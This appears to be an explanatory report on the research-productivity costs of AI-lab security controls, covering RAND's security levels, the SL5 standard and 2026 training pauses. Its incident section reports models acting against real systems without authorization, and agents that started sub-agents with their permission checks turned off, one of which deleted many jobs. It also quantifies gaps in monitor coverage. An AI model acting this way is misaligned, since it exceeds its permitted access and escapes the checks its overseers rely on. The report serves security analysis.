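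A second concern soon prolonged the disruption. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights.

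OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this training, a model receives rewards for good results on tasks, which often require it to run code. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the largest planned training run was still on hold, along with many research workloads. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted that run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

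Anthropic's halts followed incidents involving its own models. On July 30 it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three cases. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case. It had deliberately given models internet access and run one hacking challenge 122 times. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, but two came from an OpenAI model.

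Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. For several weeks it also paused higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks. The company told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By August 31 most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring software.

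| Developer | What it halted | When | Position at the last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Advanced models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | From July 2026 | Some workloads still paused on August 18 |
| OpenAI | Astra work below the new security standard | From August 7 | Many workloads still paused on August 18 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
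| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Restarted |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | After the incidents | Resumed by August 31 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most training resumed by August 31 |

### Anthropic's reassignment of engineers

Anthropic's largest known diversion of staff began in early April, months before the incidents. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. New models were becoming more attractive to thieves, and employees were using far more agents than the old access rules could handle.

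Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict security criteria before its members could return to their usual work. Most had done so by early summer.

Three months of work by 150 people is about 38 person-years. That figure is only an illustration, because Anthropic didn't publish how long each person stayed, and it leaves out the researchers. In that time, the engineers reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to weights and customer data, retired old systems and improved the isolation of others. The company gave up product features in exchange, but some of the security work would have been necessary later anyway.

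Anthropic made another halt that month, freezing all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month because its teams were creating new ones faster than anyone could check them. Some environments rewarded models for cheating. Reviewers found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and reinstated those only after repairs. A company that measured such a freeze only by the month of halted changes would leave out the benefit of better training afterward.

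### What the halts cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company published no figure for lost staff time. It had reason to stress the disruption, since the same announcement defended its handling of the Hugging Face incident. But it also had reason not to tell customers and investors about delays, so the statement is credible evidence that the disruption was serious.

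A two-week pause is almost 4 percent of a year, so if it stopped a fifth of a company's research and the rest continued normally, the company would lose less than 1 percent of the year's research output. A particular model could still be delayed by the full two weeks, because later tests can't begin until its training finishes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters on the day of the announcement that there was "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the field. A company under that pressure may care more about the release date than the lost research time.

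OpenAI's new monitoring system checks every step of a model's work for signs of trouble, and other AI programs then investigate anything suspicious. The company estimated that this ongoing monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. On a fixed set of computers, a fully monitored workload would therefore get 1/1.2, or 83 percent, of the computing power it had before. If only half the original workload needed monitoring, the fraction would be 1/1.1, or 91 percent. The extra computing power needed varies widely between workloads, and the estimate does not cover researchers' time.

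False alarms take researchers' time as well. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's monitoring software for tests acts sooner, blocking the suspicious step, ending the task and alerting a person. If a false alarm ends a task that an agent has worked on for six hours, a researcher may have to start it again.

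These halts are better evidence of how a shutdown disrupts research than of how daily security burdens staff, because nobody searched researchers' bags or asked them to wait for a clearance. But some of the lasting changes do affect staff. Researchers now use agents for much of their programming, so a rule that keeps an agent off the internet also slows the person who relies on it.

### Where the controls don't reach

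Some of these controls cover less than their names suggest. Anthropic uses one of its models to check records of its agents' actions for misconduct. According to the commentary on ai.rud.is about the August 2026 report, this monitor read 25 percent of the important actions by common programming agents but only 0.2 percent of some other agent traffic. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred in that lightly monitored traffic. If an agent made 100 separate requests there and the monitor chose requests at random, the monitor would have about an 18 percent chance of reading at least one.

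In another case from the same report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs disappeared. Its monitoring system had not covered the employee's agents, so the company had no record to confirm its view that the deletion was a mistake. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

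The case complicates the usual comparison between security and productivity. The employee avoided some interruptions because the control was missing, but colleagues presumably lost much more time to the deletion. Counting only the delays caused by permission checks would leave out the accidents those checks prevent.

Controls on weights also don't stop every kind of unauthorized use. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a software flaw to obtain a key to its models. The key gave them access to an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors never reached the weights, so limits on copying weights would not have prevented the access.

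### Opinions on how secure the developers are

RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. Anthropic reached a similar view about the most capable attackers in its August 2026 report. According to ai.rud.is, the company acknowledged that it could not reliably stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, and added that no other leading developer could either. Its admission about itself deserves more weight than its opinion of competitors, because it knows its own weaknesses and gains little by admitting them, but can't inspect other companies' systems.

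The stated aims of ASL-3 put Anthropic closest to SL3 on RAND's scale. The 2025 standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and broad, untargeted operations by states, but excludes state programs that target Anthropic specifically. It also excludes any insider who has, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders too, so Anthropic may fall short of it there. This comparison is based on Anthropic's aims, and only tests by skilled attackers could show whether the company has met them.

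The standard's scope depends on who counts as an insider. A technician at a cloud company may have no permission to read the weights but still be able to touch the machines that process them. If such technicians count as insiders with access, the standard doesn't require Anthropic to defend against a large group of people who work for other companies. If they don't, Anthropic has to defend against them, and its protection depends partly on how carefully its suppliers control their own staff.

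RAND's levels are cumulative, so a developer can also have some controls from a higher level without reaching that level. Anthropic's bandwidth limits resemble a measure that RAND lists at SL4, and OpenAI's air-gapped systems resemble part of SL5, but neither would stop an attacker who found an easier route.

Anthropic expects security to become harder. As it grows, it rents computers from more suppliers, some with weaker security than others. Better AI models help attackers as well as defenders. As developers make it harder to copy a model through its answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

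## Which findings carry over to frontier AI research

AI developers can probably protect model weights while disrupting research only moderately, because weights are enormous files that already sit on servers and researchers seldom need to copy them. Protecting algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind the models, would be far more disruptive because researchers exchange those insights whenever they talk, share code or read a colleague's results.

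Nobody appears to have published a measurement of either cost. The evidence consists of expert opinion, a draft standard and comparisons with older organizations, whose work resembles AI research in some ways but differs sharply in others.

### Open-source packages on an isolated network

AI researchers build on open-source packages, as weapons scientists do, so an isolated network for AI research would also need a local store of approved software. Slow approval would hurt AI developers more because their field moves faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a team whose methods are a month out of date needs about 9 percent more computing power to match a rival. One late package would rarely put a team that far behind, but delaying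 every update by a month could.

A developer could rely less on outsiders by replacing public packages with its own, and its coding models could write much of the code. But the replacements would have far fewer users, so fewer people would find their flaws. The job is also very large. IFP, the American think tank that published Nevo's proposal for a sprint toward SL5, estimates that leading AI companies have up to billions of lines of code. Replacing small, obscure packages and auditing the large ones seems more realistic than rewriting everything.

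Coding models give AI developers an advantage that no older organization had. Los Alamos waited seven months after its agreement with OpenAI before a model ran on its classified network. A developer that trains a model inside an isolated network can use it there as soon as it is ready. Researchers could then use the model to answer many of the questions they now take to the web.

*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short forum post addressed to heads of security, proposes that the company record, with employees' consent, which other websites they use and look for a substitute for each, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. This would show managers which sites researchers depend on before anyone loses access.

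### Getting results out

At Livermore, two people read every text file before it leaves the classified network. A developer that wants to protect only its model weights can instead cap outgoing data, as Anthropic does, and let small files through without review. Most AI researchers already send instructions to a remote cluster and get small results back, so the cap would change little about how they work.

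Interpretability research, which studies the numbers inside a model as it works, is an exception. Suppose a model has 2 terabytes of weights and 100 layers, and each layer produces 10,000 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). At two bytes per number, one token yields 2 megabytes of data, and a million tokens yield 2 terabytes, as much as the weights. Researchers would have to analyze this data inside the secure environment and bring out only summaries.

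Other safety research needs close access to the newest models, for example to test whether a monitoring system catches a misbehaving model. Strict limits on who may use those models could therefore slow safety work more than ordinary product development.

Limiting how much data can leave a developer's network does almost nothing to protect research insights, because a useful training trick, like a trading firm's signal, can fit in a few sentences. A developer that wants to keep such tricks secret has to inspect the contents of outgoing data, as the trading firms do, and persuade its staff not to disclose them.

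### Ideas that cross teams

Compartments would probably reduce AI developers' productivity more than any other control on people, because a discovery about training data can change how another team designs a model or runs its reinforcement learning. Oppenheimer dealt with the same problem at Los Alamos by allowing free discussion inside the fence.

An AI company can let its staff discuss their work openly with each other only if it trusts all of them, because a spy among them would learn more. A company is also less able to keep information inside than a wartime laboratory was, since its researchers go home each evening, attend conferences and change employers.

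AI assistants create a problem that the older organizations never faced. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal one compartment's secrets to people in another. A company could give each compartment its own assistant with access only to that compartment's code, but those assistants would be less useful for questions that involve several teams.

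Gross's study of secret patents is somewhat encouraging because it found no detectable loss of follow-on work when firms could ask permission to share their inventions. An AI developer could appoint a few researchers to read work from different compartments and tell managers when two teams should talk. This would preserve some useful exchanges, but those researchers would become the most valuable targets for a spy.

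### Foreign staff

The weapons laboratories could keep foreign scientists on the unclassified side, where most of their research took place. AI companies also recruit many of their researchers from abroad, but their most valuable research is their most secret, so they have fewer good jobs to offer people they can't clear.

A clearance rule could reduce output more than all the delays discussed so far. If a third of the research staff couldn't get access and had nothing equally useful to do, the company would lose a third of its research labor at once. Some of those people would take what they knew to competitors, which is the leak the rule was meant to prevent. The refusals at Los Alamos in 1999 suggest that some of the best candidates would also turn down offers before anyone asked them to apply for a clearance.

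Private companies could set their own standard for trust based on conduct instead of citizenship, as trading firms can. It is much less certain whether private background checks could catch a spy trained by a foreign state.

### Shared clusters

AI researchers run their experiments on shared clusters, so an incident in one project can stop many others. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain an attack. It adds that monitoring methods used on office networks may not handle the volume of data in AI work.

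The 2004 stand-down at Los Alamos suggests that halting only the activity under investigation is far cheaper than halting everything. Suppose a cluster costs $1 million a day and serves 50 projects of equal size. Stopping the whole cluster for two days to investigate one project wastes $2 million, while stopping only that project wastes $40,000. A company can do the latter only if it has built the cluster so that staff can cut off one project without disturbing the rest.

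The table covers four smaller controls. Nobody has tested them on AI researchers, so the last column is a judgment based on how each control works.

| Control | What is different in AI research | Does the older evidence apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated logins | Agents can keep working while a person logs in | Mostly, for the people |
| Program allowlists | Researchers and agents write new programs all day | Poorly; they need a confined space for unapproved code |
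| Secure rooms | Staff are used to working from home and while traveling | Yes, and the change may feel harsher |
| Paid leave before joining a rival | Some methods lose their value in weeks, others last for years | Only for short-lived methods |

### RAND's levels for algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition covers training a model, improving it afterward and running it efficiently. It excludes weights, raw data and public knowledge.

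The RAND team listed 44 ways an attacker could obtain insights, 38 of which also apply to model weights. The other six include watching someone's screen, drawing out secrets in conversation and recruiting former employees. Participants gave the highest priority to attacks on people, because an employee can reveal a secret at a party without touching a computer.

The study then sets out five insight security levels. Each includes the measures of the levels below it and the matching protection for weights.

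| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on research that RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Attack detection on important computers, private AI systems for internal tests | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it, approved browser extensions, exit procedures for leavers | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code words and access lists, no personal devices or removable media, limits on copying text and taking screenshots | Noticeable |
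| ISL4 | Air-gapped networks, no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere, remote work only from approved places, strict rules on foreign travel, searches on leaving | Likely to reshape how the organization works |
| ISL5 | Complete isolation, cleared staff, no remote work, on-site living quarters, nobody working in more than one of the top compartments | Severe limits on flexibility |

The demands on staff jump between ISL3 and ISL4. The RAND team thinks ISL3 is within the range of what security-conscious defense contractors already do. That is only partly reassuring, because contractors' engineers can wait months for new software, and nobody knows how much of that wait a faster-moving company could avoid. At ISL4, staff must follow rules on social media and report personal relationships. They must also take vacations and rotate jobs, so that colleagues may notice something wrong while the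 usual person is away.

Two of the harshest measures at ISL5 conflict with how AI research works. The first is a ban on crossing compartments, which the RAND team acknowledges is particularly difficult because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. The second is that the restrictions allow no exceptions, even when a system has failed. A researcher who needed help from another compartment to repair a failed training run might have to leave an expensive cluster idle.

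RAND expects security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights. A company can put a file of weights behind a narrow interface without restricting most of its staff, but protecting an idea means restricting everyone who knows it. A developer can therefore protect the two at different levels, and the study gives the example of weights at the fourth level and insights at the second. That developer would accept that a capable state might learn its methods but would make it hard for the state to copy the finished model.

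Whether a developer should give priority to protecting its model weights or its research methods depends on what a thief could do with each. Stolen weights are useful immediately, while a stolen method helps only a thief with enough computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Such a thief, however, can use the method in every later model. A developer that fears well-resourced rivals therefore has more reason to protect its methods, while one that fears terrorists should worry more about its weights.

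### What RAND's experts disagreed about

The RAND team held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten people attended, ten others contributed by worksheet, and the team interviewed eight experts. Participants judged whether each attack was feasible for attackers of different strengths and whether each level of security would stop it. The team compared the two sets of answers to find levels that looked too weak or too strong, then adjusted the measures.

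The study collected experts' judgments about attack and defense. It did not measure productivity, such as how many experiments a team completes under each security level. Its participant table lists four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in espionage against people, but only one AI researcher and one expert in AI safety. The group was therefore well qualified to judge what would stop a spy, but less so to judge how much work a researcher could still do.

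Experts broadly agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, and on the need for compartments and checks on staff. They disagreed about costly physical measures such as shielded rooms. Participants from intelligence mostly considered these essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

Measures that would greatly reduce productivity were highly controversial, but few people on either side disputed that strong security was needed or that it would slow work down a lot. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the lost productivity for a particular organization. Measuring that loss would therefore help a great deal, though the two sides would still have to agree on how much the secrets are worth.

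The study also doesn't rank the measures within a level. A developer that can implement only half of ISL4 can't tell from the list which half to choose, or which measures slow research a lot while adding little protection. The compliance interviews from commercial companies suggest removing these measures first.

### How the SL5 standard tries to keep research moving

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in 2025, has tried to design a secure environment in which researchers could still work. The group wants American developers to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), the first draft of the standard, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and secure chips.

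The draft puts all of a developer's most sensitive work on an air-gapped network, which may include offices in a city as well as data centers. Inside it are smaller "Weight Enclaves", which hold the weights and any system that needs direct access to them. The two areas have very different rules:

| | Weight Enclave | Rest of the isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Training, running and fine-tuning the most capable models; interpretability | Designing experiments, writing code, testing new ideas |
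| New code | Runs only after testing and a cryptographic signature | May run without full human review in a confined environment |
| Interactive programming | Banned | Allowed |
| Data going out | A hardware limit on speed | No connection to outside networks |

This is the "islands" approach on a smaller scale, with the strictest rules applying only to the part that holds the weights. It also addresses the problem with allowlists, because a researcher or an AI agent can write a new program and run it immediately in the outer area, where a mistake can do limited harm. If a fifth of programs need the enclave and each waits a day for testing and a signature, the other four fifths still run without delay.

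The draft suggests several ways to stay below the speed limit. A developer can move data-heavy work into the enclave, or summarize results before they leave. It can also send out a model's answers without the intermediate reasoning. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning for every 1,000 tokens of answer, this cuts the volume by 90 percent. Researchers who study the reasoning would need to work inside the enclave.

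Another suggestion is to have the most capable model write a high-level plan inside the enclave and less capable models outside carry it out. That protects the weights, but the weaker models may make mistakes that the stronger one would have avoided. This problem would get worse as the gap in capability widened.

Other parts of the draft would burden research considerably. Each enclave must sit in a single facility, and enclaves may not connect to each other over a network. Any transfer above the speed limit must use encrypted disks or similar media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centers, and they ask for better ideas.

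Incoming data would also wait in a staging area while software checks it for material designed to corrupt a model and people review whatever the software flags. AI developers would therefore lose the speed of Livermore's unreviewed inbound link. Reliably detecting such attacks is still an unsolved research problem, and a cautious company could hold back a lot of harmless data.

The rules on building access may be the hardest to live with. All terminals on the isolated network must be in hardened areas without wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Only people with the highest of five private trust levels may enter without a continuous escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. If 100 researchers had a lower level and one escort could watch ten of them, ten highly trusted employees would spend their days as escorts. The draft describes the top level as one for custodians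 of the weights, so a company would have to either give it to far more people than that description suggests or accept the escorts.

The draft leaves open how to screen staff who aren't US citizens and whether private screening is good enough. Its acknowledgments name senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, with a note that they don't necessarily endorse everything in it. Their involvement suggests that both companies take the project seriously, but it isn't evidence that researchers could work well under the rules.

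### Whether the cost is bearable

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cites quantitative trading firms as evidence that private companies can keep valuable ideas secret. Their secrets, like many in AI, could pass to a competitor in a short conversation, yet the firms stay ahead. The comparison supports using filtered networks, monitored transfers and strict contracts, which the firms use without obvious damage to their research. It is weaker evidence that these controls would stop spies, since even ordinary employees got code out of Goldman, Société Générale and Citadel. The firms' profits also don't measure how much the controls slowed their research.

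In 2024 Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described ASL-4, then the next level on the company's own safety scale, as roughly the most Anthropic could do before security began to interfere heavily with its research and products. He knew the company's work well, so his opinion is more informative than an outsider's. But he was forecasting the effect of controls that Anthropic had not yet tried, and he gave no numerical estimate.

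Critics on AI safety forums doubt that companies would ever accept full isolation. They say organizations ask for very strong protection, refuse it once they learn what it requires, and then adopt something weaker that they describe as equivalent. This is plausible because, as IFP points out, a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same. Defense contractors accept isolation because their customer requires it of every bidder, but most AI customers don't require it.

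In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted valuable training for weeks and kept some of the new restrictions afterward, which weakens the strongest version of this criticism. But both companies were responding to embarrassing incidents, and a pause of several weeks is much easier to accept than years on an isolated network.

Some people who expect strict security to slow research considerably think developers should adopt it anyway. They argue that a model capable of causing extreme harm, or of automating AI research, is worth protecting despite the delay. By that stage, governments would have a strong interest in the outcome, and selling access to customers might matter less than using the model internally. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar prediction about the value of internal use and design their standard mainly for a company close to fully automating its research.

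A company could also prepare strict security controls now and decide later whether to require them. IFP argues that building the tools for SL5 does not slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them yet. This is true of researchers' daily work, though the engineers who build the tools could have worked on something else. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* recommends trying early versions of a control on volunteers, collecting complaints and letting people go back to their old methods while the security team improves the control. Forcing an untested system on everyone in an emergency would hurt productivity much more than a trial like this.

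Rehearsing the switch to strict security could prevent a large loss of research. A rushed switch that halved output for three months would lose an eighth of a year's work. If rehearsal limited the disruption to a one-fifth drop in output for one month, the loss would be less than 2 percent of a year's work. Both cases are hypothetical, and neither includes the ongoing loss of output after the switch, which preparation can reduce but not eliminate.

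### An estimate for a whole company

In the example that introduced the slowdown formula, a researcher works at about 71 percent of their former speed. A company's research output may fall by less, because it also depends on computing power. When researchers share a fixed number of machines, some experiments have to wait for a machine, and the wait is shorter if researchers work slightly more slowly.

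A common way to express this is

**output = *L*<sup>*a*</sup> × *C*<sup>1−*a*</sup>**

*L* is the amount of effective research labor and *C* is the computing power, both relative to their level without controls. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor matters. If *a* is one half, output varies with the square root of labor. With computing power unchanged (*C* = 1), output is the square root of 0.71, or about 85 percent. A year's research would take a little over 14 months.

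The next table uses different assumptions. All its inputs are assumed except the 20 percent extra computing power for monitoring in the last row, which OpenAI estimated.

| Change from the basic case | Research output |
|---|---|
| None (71 percent speed, *a* = 0.5) | 85% |
| Labor matters less (*a* = 0.25) | 92% |
| Labor matters more (*a* = 0.75) | 78% |
| Staff work at 90 percent of their former speed | 95% |
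| Staff work at 50 percent of their former speed | 71% |
| Only 30 percent of the staff face the controls | 96% |
| A third of the staff also lose access and do no useful research | 69% |
| Monitoring all work also takes computing power | 77% |

Within these ranges, the speed of the staff matters most, followed by the loss of people. The exponent, which would be hard to measure, matters somewhat less. A company can influence the first two directly by confining strict controls to the people who need them, approving software quickly and avoiding rules that exclude a large part of its workforce. To regain its former output in the basic case, the company would need 40 percent more computing power, or 40 percent more staff of the same quality under the same controls.

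The square-root rule could be wrong in either direction. If computers were the only bottleneck, slower researchers wouldn't reduce output until the machines began to stand idle. Output would fall almost as much as individual speed if careful thought were the bottleneck. The model also leaves out any change in the quality of work, which compartments could easily lower. AI agents don't need logins, secure desks or sleep, so a company whose agents do most of the research inside the network may lose less output than the table estimates. It may lose more if the agents depend on outside data or people's approval.

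Even a loss of 15 percent could be worth accepting. In the basic case, the company falls about 1.9 months behind its former pace each year. Suppose a successful theft would erase a six-month lead. The controls would then be worthwhile if they lowered the annual chance of such a theft by more than about 31 percentage points. If only 30 percent of the staff faced the controls and the protection were the same, the threshold would fall to about 9 points. This calculation counts only the company's lead. Governments and the public would also care about what a thief might do with the model, which could justify controls that the company would reject on commercial grounds.

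The guessed inputs may soon be replaced by measurements. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page for a research fellowship, lists "air gap implementation & benchmarking researcher productivity" among the Task Force's proposed projects. The Task Force also plans to build a prototype SL5 data center with leading AI developers. If it has similar teams run the same experiments inside and outside the isolated network, and counts abandoned experiments as well as finished ones, companies could replace the 71 percent with a measured figure.
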